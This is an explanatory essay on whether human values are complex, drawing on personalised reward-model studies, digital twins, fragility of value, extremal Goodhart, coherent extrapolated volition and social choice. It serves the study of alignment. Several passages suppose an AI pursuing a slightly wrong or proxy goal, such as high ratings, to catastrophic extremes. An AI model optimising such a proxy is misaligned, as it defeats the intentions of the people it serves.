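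The collection on moral judgments, one of the four, contains no individual people, because the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a rater. For both political opinions and chatbot safety, sorting people into eight groups worked about as well as writing a separate profile for each person. Recording a person's group takes three bits, while a 100-word profile takes several hundred, so most of the profile's wording added nothing to the predictions.

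The 70% is a share of the information a handful of ratings provides about other ratings of the same kind, and those ratings may reflect only a small part of what the person values. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several different sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. Two women might both rate insults as harmless, one because she cares about free speech and the other because she grew up with four brothers. The same profile could predict both women's ratings but be wrong about one woman's other values.

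### How well people predict themselves

No model can predict noise, so the most it can achieve depends on how consistent the person is. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then answers them again two weeks later, and 82 of her answers match. By the same arithmetic as for raters of AI answers, this could happen in two ways:

- She has a usual answer to every question and gives it 90% of the time. A model that knew all her usual answers would be right 90% of the time.
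- She is certain about 64 questions and flips a coin for the other 36. A perfect model would get 64 right for sure and about 18 by luck.

The ceiling is therefore between 82% and 90%. A model that gets 74% right has reached 82% to 90% of that ceiling. Researchers usually divide by the retest figure, which gives the higher result, 90%.

Estimates of the best possible score based on repeats are too high when people remember their earlier answers, and can be too low when people really change their minds. PRISM contains only a few accidental repeats, so we can't say how close LoRe's 71% comes to that score.

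### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model far more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The language model then predicted each person's answers to survey questions from the interview transcript. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

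On questions from the General Social Survey, the agents matched about 69% of participants' answers. Participants matched about 81% of their own answers when asked again, so the agents were on average 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. In economic games, they were only 66% as accurate. Agents given only a person's demographics, such as age, sex and political views, were 71% as accurate on the survey, so the interview closed about half of the gap between those agents and the participants.

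Much of the interview was unnecessary for this purpose. The agents still reached 79% with a random 80% of the transcript removed, and 83% with a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript. A few pages about someone therefore contain most of what this model could use, though a better model might get more out of the rest.

Later studies call such agents digital twins. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions, repeating some to measure consistency. The twins matched about 72% of people's answers, while the people matched 82% of their own earlier answers. The ratio, 88%, is close to what Park and colleagues found.

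Many of the same researchers then tested digital twins on new material and got much weaker results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Development* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

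The high ratios and the low correlations can both be right. Suppose 80% of people say they would return a lost wallet, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time. A twin that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, or 94% of the retest figure, using no information about any individual. Accuracy therefore includes credit for predicting common answers, which the population model can already do. Correlation measures only how well the twin distinguishes one person from another, so it is the better guide to how much of K(person|population) the twin has captured.

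*PRISM-X* found a similar split. Its researchers had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and about how AI should behave. The simulated users then had to pick that participant's favourite of four chat models. They were right 40.1% of the time after reading the participant's real conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding their own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on their favourite 68.8% of the time, but they gave both in the same session, so this figure measures consistency between two questions rather than over time.

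The simulated users matched the participants as a whole much better than they matched individuals. The four models' overall popularity in the simulation correlated at 0.98 or higher with their popularity among real people, although that correlation rests on only four data points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate individuals better. If they do so from the same short texts, that would be evidence that describing a person takes little information beyond a model of everyone, and that the older models failed to use some of the information in the texts.

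### What a short personal part can hide

Several of the most impressive results come from simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues learned 32 functions and then predicted about 70% of a new rater's choices from ten examples, and more from 30. But they had created each rater by randomly choosing whether it liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs, so 13 bits describe a rater completely.

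Shenfeld and colleagues built one of their datasets from simulated users who each had two of 14 possible traits. That allows 84 different users, so specifying one takes less than seven bits. They also had to add simulated ratings to PRISM, because its participants rarely judged the same answers, and the gains on this enlarged version levelled off after six functions. People simulated by language models tend to be more alike than real people, so six may be too few for humans.

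The number of functions also depends on how much data each person supplies. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it with 40 choices per user, and nobody can estimate 500 weights reliably from 40 yes-or-no choices. Even if people differed in 500 ways, the best predictor on such data would use only a few. There is a simple limit here too. Once the questions are fixed, four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of person, so a model that learns from four choices can't discover more than four bits about anyone. (PRISM participants wrote their own questions, which reveal something as well.)

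Adding more people to the data would help in a different way. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error stays above zero however many examples each rater provides. A function that matters only to people missing from the data can't be learned from it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports 1,287 people with usable data in PRISM, with about six conversations each. The Reddit set has thousands of choices per person but only 40 people.

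The tasks are also narrow. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to choose from, so many papers rely on it. The models in PRISM had instructions to keep answers under 50 words. *P-GenRM* argues that a fixed set of dimensions can't cover what people look for and lets a language model write new criteria for each user, such as nuance or philosophical engagement.

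Average accuracy also gives little weight to values that rarely affect a choice. Suppose a man promised his dying brother that he would never sell the family farm. A model with no information about the promise could correctly predict 999 of his next 1,000 choices and still be wrong about the one that matters most to him. A person might have hundreds of such commitments, each relevant too rarely to show up in 20 ratings of chatbot answers. Together they could take thousands of bits to describe, even given a perfect model of humanity.

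The personal part is small partly because Barreto and colleagues chose to use many more shared numbers than personal ones, so that the model can adapt quickly to a new person. Their shared functions are part of a language model with about two billion parameters, and each person adds 32. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models commonly score an answer from a language model's internal representation of it. In the models they tabulate, this representation is a list of between 768 and 12,288 numbers, and producing it takes the whole network.

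Most of those parameters presumably encode grammar and facts, so their number doesn't measure how long a description of people's shared values would be. But a personal weight means nothing without the function it multiplies. Recording that the sister's weight on warmth is 0.7 takes a few bits, while describing how to recognise warmth in any answer to any question may take millions.

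## What the evidence means for the claim that human values are complex

If a description of one person's values consists mostly of concepts that other people share, such as warmth, the complexity-of-value thesis should hold for one person almost as well as for humanity. Yudkowsky's examples concern individuals. In one essay, someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but doesn't specify that she should survive or escape without terrible burns. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the essay's conclusion that a finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make", but wouldn't necessarily be short. That conclusion is also about one person's judgments.

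### Taking everyone else away

In the invented population whose values were mostly shared, listing everyone's values would take eight trillion bits, while listing one person's would take about a million. But that person's values would still include the whole shared core, so a programmer would find them nearly as hard to write down as humanity's average.

One person's description was just as long in the mostly individual population, so the thesis would hold for individuals there too. It could hold for humanity's average but not for individuals only if people's values were each simple but varied widely from person to person, like those of the citizens who each cared about one cause out of a thousand. Real people don't seem to be like that. One person usually wants most of the things on Frankena's list at once, including life, knowledge, love, fairness and freedom.

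The argument therefore depends on whether those things are complicated in themselves, which the evolutionary argument suggests but doesn't establish.

### What a short score leaves out

Surveys and choice experiments seem to show that an individual's values are simple. Two numbers describe Nadia's priorities fairly well, models with a few weights predict most of a person's kidney choices, and one personalised reward model barely improved when it used more than six shared functions.

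But these descriptions are short partly because they rely on concepts that the reader already has. A customer in a restaurant can order "number 14, no onions" because the kitchen has the recipe. Similarly, a benevolence score of 4 means something only to a reader who knows what benevolence is. Roughly,

K(person) ≤ K(concepts) + K(scores | concepts) + c.

Surveys provide evidence about the second term but can't measure the first, because respondents already understand the questions, and students could usually recognise examples of a value that only foreign students had suggested. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a good future as one in which conscious beings enjoy varied experiences, learn, and choose freely, but adds that these short English words hide a lot of detail.

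This explains how simple scores could come from complicated people, but it doesn't show that the concepts need long descriptions. Some of the detail may also be knowledge about the world. An AI needs to know that fire burns skin before it can rescue anyone safely, but that is a fact of biology that a capable AI would learn anyway. The relevant quantity may therefore be K(values | facts), which could be much smaller than K(values).

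### People who suspect that their values are simple

In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, questions the claim that human values are complex. People's apparent values are complicated, but Dai suggests that many of them may be mere behaviour, which people would discard after enough reflection. For example, Dai gets bored but sees no clear reason to preserve boredom as a value. If a person's real values are the ones they would endorse on reflection, someone who believes their values are simple might be right.

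One commenter replied that simple values are unlikely from the start, because few possible goals are simple and human brains weren't built around any of them. The commenter compared expecting everything in a brain to reduce to a short rule with expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of what a brain contains clearly isn't relevant to values, such as the random cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, so defenders of the thesis have to show that much of the rest is relevant. The comparison with air also assumes that nothing pushes values towards simplicity, but reflection might do so in people who find simple principles more convincing.

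Even values that seem simple can take a lot of detail to specify. Someone who cares only about pleasure still has to say which physical processes count as pleasure and how to compare infinitely large worlds. Another commenter pointed out that utilitarians had worked on such problems for 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to program. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write a correct goal into a program, but it doesn't show that ordinary human values are much more complex than a pleasure-seeker's, because the same difficulty could apply to any value system that covers every situation.

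Some values might also survive reflection because holding them makes people resist reasoning that would change them. A woman who loves her children will probably resist any train of thought that ends with her no longer caring about them. But beliefs can persist in the same way even when they are wrong.

The discussion also raised the possibility that reflection would lead people in different directions. Someone who distrusts simple theories would start by defending their complicated values, while someone who likes simple theories would start by questioning theirs. Values might then remain complex after reflection for only some people. The case for complexity is stronger for the values people have now, since a simple theory tends to contradict much of what they say and do.

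### Complex values and simple futures

Dai also distinguishes complex values from complex outcomes. Dai's example is an alien with every human value plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter that feels maximum pleasure. While the alien has no way to do this, it behaves much like a person. But if a powerful AI acted on the alien's values, the universe would become monotonous, even though those values are at least as complex as ours. Simple goals can also produce complex outcomes. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but games between good players are very complicated.

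Something similar could be true of people, because many of their desires are easy to satisfy with enough resources. Suppose that a home, friends, good food and a garden are together worth at most 100 points to a woman, while every new inhabited planet is worth one point. If a million planets are available, an AI given only the planet part of her values could achieve 1,000,000 of a possible 1,000,100 points. A full description of her values might take a million bits, but a short description would be enough for the AI to achieve nearly all the points.

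This works only if her values can simply be added together. If an inhabited planet is worth something to her only when its inhabitants are conscious, consciousness multiplies the value of everything else. An AI that ignored consciousness could fill a million planets with unconscious machines and achieve nothing she wants. Dai accepts that an AI would need to know about any values that interact like this.

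### Why a nearly correct goal might fail

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky supports the title's claim with examples of minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Another might produce the feeling of discovery or friendship without any real discoveries or friends. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

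The LessWrong Wiki entry on complexity of value compares getting human values almost right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison shows that fragility is different from complexity. A ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits to describe, but one wrong digit makes it useless, whereas a long novel takes millions of bits and can lose a page without much harm. So even if each person's values had a short description, a small error in it could be disastrous, while most errors in a long description could be harmless.

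The usual explanation for fragility is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Suppose a man always prefers the warmer of two baths between 20 and 38 degrees. "Warmer is better" correctly predicts all his choices in that range, so observing thousands more of them wouldn't reveal that the rule fails at higher temperatures. But an AI that followed the rule and made his bath as warm as possible would scald him.

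The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general version in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Within a limited range of options, a correct goal and a slightly wrong one may produce almost the same ranking. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, in which the two rankings may no longer be related. If so, the option ranked highest under the wrong goal is, on average, no better under the correct goal than one picked at random. Carlsmith notes that the argument isn't airtight because it doesn't explain when or why the relationship breaks down.

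Moral theories also agree on ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might require filling the universe with drugged rats, while a religious morality might require everyone to sing hymns forever. Alexander compares the theories to train lines that share several stations and then go in opposite directions.

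Nearly all the evidence about people's values comes from familiar situations, where different value systems mostly agree. A model might predict every rating someone gives to chatbot answers and still be badly wrong about what that person would want from a civilisation that spans the galaxy.

### If small differences are fatal, why trust other people?

Carlsmith then applies the argument to humans. Alignment researchers often use an AI that turns everything into paperclips as an example of a powerful system with worthless goals. He asks whether people might be "paperclippers" to each other:

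1. Extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal produces a nearly worthless future.
2. Some agent will eventually optimise the future to an extreme degree.
3. Other people's values differ at least slightly from yours, even after reflection.
4. Another person with that much power would therefore produce a future that is nearly worthless to you.
5. Your own values also change, so you shouldn't trust your future self either.

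The third step is plausible. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept repeating the best experience forever or living in a perfect simulation, two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, but classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and could consider an empty future ideal.

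In the last step of the argument, Carlsmith imagines someone whose values shift slightly after reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion. Under the argument's assumptions, the only safe dictator would be that person at one precise moment, which has already passed. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He uses the argument to show where the assumptions lead, and he thinks that many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser.

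AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) makes a related argument that differences between people's values are a practical risk. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together against poverty today, but if AI gave either of them enough power, the other might see the result as a catastrophe. It also quotes an example from Katja Grace, its main author, of how limited resources can create conflict. One person wants everything to be red, and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they have to compete.

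The number of bits separating two value systems doesn't measure how badly they conflict. "Make everything red" and "make everything cubic" differ by one word. Two complete egoists may differ only in whose name appears in the rule. So even if K(person|population) is tiny, one person's ideal future could be terrible for another.

Changes within one person are probably a smaller problem than the survey figures suggest. Much of the change between two surveys is noise, and in the Australian study, people's most important values were usually the most stable. But one premise of the argument is that any difference at all is fatal, and if that is true, mostly stable values aren't enough.

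### Ways out of the argument

Someone could reject the third step by predicting that people's values would converge if they reflected on them. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. No one has shown that sharing bodies, genes and ways of learning makes humans similar enough to avoid extremal Goodhart. Dai's discussion suggests that reflection could instead make people's values differ more.

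People's values may also refer to each other. If a man wants his neighbours to get what they want, an AI that optimises his values will also take account of theirs, however unusual they are. Including this wish adds little to a description of his values, since "what my neighbours want" is short. His concern protects the neighbours only if he would still care about them after reflection, and care enough compared with his other goals.

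Limited desires, which people can fully satisfy, also reduce conflict. In a world where everybody wants plenty of good food for themselves and nobody cares whether others starve, people couldn't safely put one another in charge, but they would all be happy with an AI that fed everyone. Carlsmith replies that if limited desires solve the problem between humans, developers might be able to give an AI limited desires too. That would weaken the case that AI, like other people, is extremely dangerous.

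Grace doubts that value is so fragile. She compares Yudkowsky's examples, which leave out something obvious such as consciousness, to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system that has seen many faces makes smaller and less damaging errors, so she expects learned values to come closer to ours than values that somebody writes down. She also thinks the danger depends on how fast AI systems gain influence. If they gain it gradually, people may be able to correct them, much as laws and social pressure already restrain people and companies with harmful goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) later gave a longer list of gaps in the case that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival.

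The face example doesn't distinguish between generating a typical face and searching for the image that scores highest. A system that generates typical faces produces convincing ones, but searching for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier often gives noisy patterns that no person would recognise. Slightly wrong values might therefore be safe in an AI that acts as a decent person typically would, but not in one that searches for the highest possible score. Whether two value systems are "close" also depends on who is comparing them, since descriptions that are almost identical inside an AI could mean very different things to a person.

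### Have language models already learned human values?

Most of these arguments began with goals that a programmer would write. Language models learn from human text instead, and Barnett argues that this makes specifying values easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. By specifying values, he means producing a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. In 2023, he thought GPT-4 was already close, since it gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what users meant. He doesn't claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought an advanced AI would fail to understand people.

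Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is making an AI want the right things, and that complexity makes this harder because developers have to get a long, detailed goal into its preferences instead of a single bit. Barnett agrees that understanding human values isn't the same as caring about them, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares.

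A commenter summarised Barnett's position as a very short program, "now call GPT and ask it what's good". Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and doesn't solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas an AI could have a language model built in. This is fair, but neither program makes an AI follow the advice.

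Conditional description length helps explain the disagreement. K(human values) may be large, while K(human values | language model) is small because the model already contains most of the information. One commenter argued that the relevant length is that of the goal for an AI that already has a detailed model of the world. Even then, training might give the AI a different, shorter goal that works equally well during training, such as getting high ratings.

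The original thesis still stands after this debate. Arbital defines it as a claim about how much data an AI needs if it can't look at humans again. Language models are consistent with that claim because they contain a huge amount of data about humans. Barnett himself takes the complexity of values to mean that an AI has to learn them. But developers can now get the necessary data more easily, because much of it is a by-product of training a model to predict text.

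In a later comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. Older thought experiments imagined an AI that took a request for paperclips literally and pursued it regardless of the consequences, while language models usually follow the intention behind a request. This is good evidence against the idea that a capable AI must interpret instructions literally. It is weaker evidence about extremal Goodhart, because most requests don't involve searching for the best possible arrangement of the universe.

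### How compactly models represent right and wrong

Researchers have also looked for moral concepts inside language models. A model represents text as a list of numbers, and a linear probe tests whether one direction through those numbers tracks a concept. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the concerns in moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, correspond to clearly separable directions. This separation appears during pretraining, when the model is only learning to predict text, and resembles the separation in text that people have labelled.

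This suggests that an AI developer could point to a moral concept with relatively little information. If a model's list has 4,096 numbers and each number in a direction takes eight bits, six directions take about 25 kilobytes. But the directions have meaning only in combination with the rest of the network, so this figure limits only the conditional length, which is the length of a description that takes the network as given. We can infer almost nothing from it about K(human values).

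The concepts also don't reduce to a single sense of right and wrong. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained separate probes for six moral foundations. The average cosine similarity between pairs of the probes' directions was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If every pair were equally similar, the best single direction would capture only about 38% of the variation among the six.

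The researchers also found directions for moral dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict, and these took even more information to describe. A dilemma's two foundations accounted for part of its direction, and did so 2.7 times as well as a mismatched pair. But most of the direction's variance was specific to the conflict. If models represent trade-offs roughly as people do, a list of someone's values would leave out much of how that person resolves conflicts between them. However, some of the extra structure may come from the dilemmas' topics, which would make the trade-offs look more complicated than they are.

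A short pointer can also pick out the wrong thing. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some models mix up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, ratings of grammaticality correlated with morality at 0.48, and ratings of economic value at 0.73. In Mistral-Large 3, a much larger model, the correlation for economic value was only 0.28. A developer who told an AI to maximise "good" as Qwen represents it might partly be asking for wealth and correct grammar. This small error might never matter in ordinary conversation, but extremal Goodhart could make it dangerous under strong optimisation.

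If models do supply most of the shared core, describing the average of the invented population with mostly shared values might take little more than a short pointer. Describing a particular person in that population would take the pointer plus another 1,000 bits.

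## Whether one person is an easier target for an AI than humanity

If description length were all that mattered, aligning an AI with humanity's average values might be slightly easier than aligning it with any particular person's. But developers also have to find the right description, which can be hard even when it is short.

Suppose an AI controls the heating in a block of flats. If it serves only one tenant, it doesn't have to combine her wishes with those of her forty neighbours. But it still has to find out that she values warmth and low bills, and decide what to do when the two conflict.

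People disagree about how much easier it would be to align an AI with one person than with humanity. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that aligning an AI with a single person would be much harder than then extending that to a group. Another thought extending it to a group would be harder, because people's interests conflict and an AI can't serve a common interest that doesn't exist.

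### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want after learning and thinking more, involves all three jobs. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

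In other cases, the AI has to do more than fill in one missing fact. Fred also wants to kill Steve and tells himself that this would protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave this wish out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would reject it. The AI therefore has to decide which conflicting wishes to follow even when it extrapolates only one person.

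Yudkowsky names three things that make this harder:

- **Spread** is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. A student who might become a nun or a banker, depending on whom she meets at university, has a lot of spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A father is muddled if he would resent his daughter for moving in with him and also resent her for staying away.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

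Muddle is different from occasion noise. If researchers asked the father the same question every week, they could average out his moods, but he would still resent both outcomes.

For humanity as a whole, the AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making something happen. If the extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop or consult its programmers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, likewise limits the AI to what most people would predictably want alike. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, for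 example, even if they agreed on little else.

Humanity is in some ways the easier target, because the AI can leave a question open when people disagree about it, and because a population can be more predictable than any of its members. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree with something, but much less sure about any individual.

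An AI aimed at one person's values would still have to understand other people. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would think after growing up further together, because someone who did all their thinking alone in a padded cell might turn out very differently. So to extrapolate one person's values, the AI would also have to predict that person's friends and opponents.

### Starting with a few similar people

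Some commentators think it would still be easier to extrapolate the values of one person, or of a few people with similar values. They point out that somebody has to decide in advance how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If it needs near-unanimity, a small minority who believe death is good for people could stop it from curing ageing. If it needs much less, 99% of people might agree to exploit the other 1%. A small group with similar values would agree about more, so the threshold would matter less. Some of them also expect that decent people's considered wishes would include respect for everybody else.

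Another commentator pointed out that if extrapolating a small group led to much the same future as extrapolating humanity, the small group would be no safer a choice. People who consider it safer probably fear that humanity would want things they find repugnant. They could reply that they only want a simpler computation with fewer places for errors, but that is a different argument, and it is weaker if populations are easier to predict.

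Others doubt that one person is so different from a group. If part of Fred wants Steve dead and another part forbids it, they argue, an AI has to reconcile those parts much as it would reconcile two people. They are right that one person's values can conflict, but Fred can sometimes settle the conflict himself by saying which part he wants to be guided by, while two people who disagree may have no one who can decide for both of them.

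### Behaviour that fits opposite values

The job of finding out what one person values may be much harder than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that tries to infer someone's values from what they do. People make mistakes, so the AI has to infer two things at once: a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which is the person's way of turning values into actions, including all their biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, a complete record of what they would do in every situation:

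p(R) = π.

Suppose Omar goes for a run every morning and eats a large bag of crisps every evening. At least five explanations fit his behaviour perfectly.

| What Omar values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Health | Picks the best option in the morning but gives in to impulse in the evening |
| Nothing | Runs in the morning and eats crisps in the evening, whatever he values |
| Running every morning and eating crisps every evening | Always picks the best option |
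| Avoiding whatever he in fact does | Always picks the worst option |
| Illness | Picks the worst option in the morning and the best in the evening |

Most people would accept the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate. The last reverses both parts of the first, so Omar has the opposite values and makes the opposite mistakes. Watching him for longer can't show which explanation is right, because all five predict the same actions in every situation, including ones nobody has observed yet.

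Scientists who face several theories that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and show that it doesn't pick out the sensible explanation. Once a program has Omar's policy, it needs only a short instruction to produce any of the degenerate explanations, such as "give one point to whatever he does". So

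K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(π) + c.

Every explanation that fits also contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c′.

Together, these points mean that no explanation of Omar's behaviour can be shorter than the degenerate ones by more than a small constant. The reversed explanation is also about as long as the sensible one, because "flip both signs" is a short instruction. An AI that relied only on behaviour and simplicity would have no good reason to think Omar wants to be healthy rather than ill.

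The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation that is.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need to include such details. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and it would be hard to prove because there are limits on proving that any particular description has to be long.

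All of this applies even to a single person whose behaviour the AI knows perfectly, so choosing one person as the target doesn't avoid it.

### Assumptions that rule out the strange answers

People face the same problem with each other and often solve it. Omar's sister can't observe his motives directly, but she would reject the idea that he runs because he wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. They hope that an AI given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

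Existing methods already rely on an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models treats choices as preferences plus random error, which rules out the idea that Omar always picks the worst option. But it handles systematic mistakes badly. Omar eats crisps every evening, so a model that assumes only random errors would infer that he strongly prefers them, even if he regrets eating them every night.

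A developer could add the assumption that people are usually right about their own mistakes, so that when Omar calls the crisps a weakness, the AI counts eating them as a mistake. This would work in many ordinary cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in different ways, and people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Any set of assumptions will therefore favour some people's idea of a mistake over others'.

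Still, if most of the assumptions belong to the shared core, a developer who found a good set for Omar could reuse most of it for his sister and her neighbours. That supports the guess that the first person would be the hardest. Language models may already contain much of what is needed, because they are trained on novels, diaries and advice columns, which are full of people judging what others really want. An AI that used those judgments would adopt the writers' assumptions, including their prejudices.

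### Twenty-three people and four verdicts

Even if an AI overcame all of these problems and knew exactly what everyone wanted, it would still have to combine their wishes, and knowing the wishes doesn't determine how to combine them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 people and three options, which could be three answers to a question about assisted dying.

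| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda rule, which standard reward training approximates, each answer gets two points for each first-place ranking and one for each second-place ranking. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.

Instant runoff eliminates C, the answer with the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.

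A third method, ranked pairs, starts from the head-to-head majorities. These form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method discards the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, so B comes first.

So each of the three answers wins under a different rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a fourth method, maximal lotteries, which picks an answer at random instead of naming a single winner. The probabilities are set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. For these 23 people, the lottery would pick B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Some newer training methods are designed to produce this kind of mixture instead of giving each answer a score.

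Specifying which of four rules to use takes only two bits, so combining people's values adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Justifying the choice is harder. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual way around Arrow's theorem is to let the group's preference between two options depend partly on how people rank the others. Many rules do this, and they can produce different winners.

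Cycles may be common when there are many possible answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain, which the paper attributes to a growing number of raters. More raters alone can't generally have that effect. If people rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle levels off at about 9% as more people take part. Adding more answers does push the chance towards certainty. But real people don't rank answers at random, so the result shows what could happen without estimating how often it does.

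### What goes wrong when developers pool choices

AI developers have only people's choices between pairs of answers, not complete rankings of the answers. Pooling many people's choices creates problems that a single consistent person's choices wouldn't.

Pooled choices conceal how much people care. Suppose two people pick answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and a third picks B 99% of the time. A wins about 54% of all comparisons. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, A leads by 1.4 points for each of the first two people and B leads by 4.6 points for the third, so B has the higher total. If all three people had instead picked A 54% of the time, the pooled percentages would be the same, but A would have the higher total. Halpern and colleagues explain that it is therefore impossible in general to tell from pooled choices which answer is best for the group.

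If one person's choices follow the formula, repeated choices reveal the size of the gap and the problem disappears. A group may not need much more data per person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how common each type of preference is.

Even with exact scores for each person, a developer would have to make a moral judgment about whether to add or multiply them. Suppose one answer is worth 2 points to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding the scores ranks the two answers equally, but multiplying them favors the first, because it leaves nobody badly off.

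Pooled results can also depend on how many versions of an answer appear. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. A developer then adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. Under the Borda rule, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets six points and B gets seven. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones, but the developer must decide which answers count as similar.

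One person with a fixed ranking wouldn't cause this reversal, but someone whose ranking changed from day to day could, because a reward model would treat their rankings from five days much like rankings from five people.

A more surprising failure is that a reward model can score B above A when every rater prefers A. Reward models score all answers with the same set of adjustable numbers, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Training optimizes the overall fit, and may get one unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen in simple reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to more flexible ones in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common in deployed chatbots.

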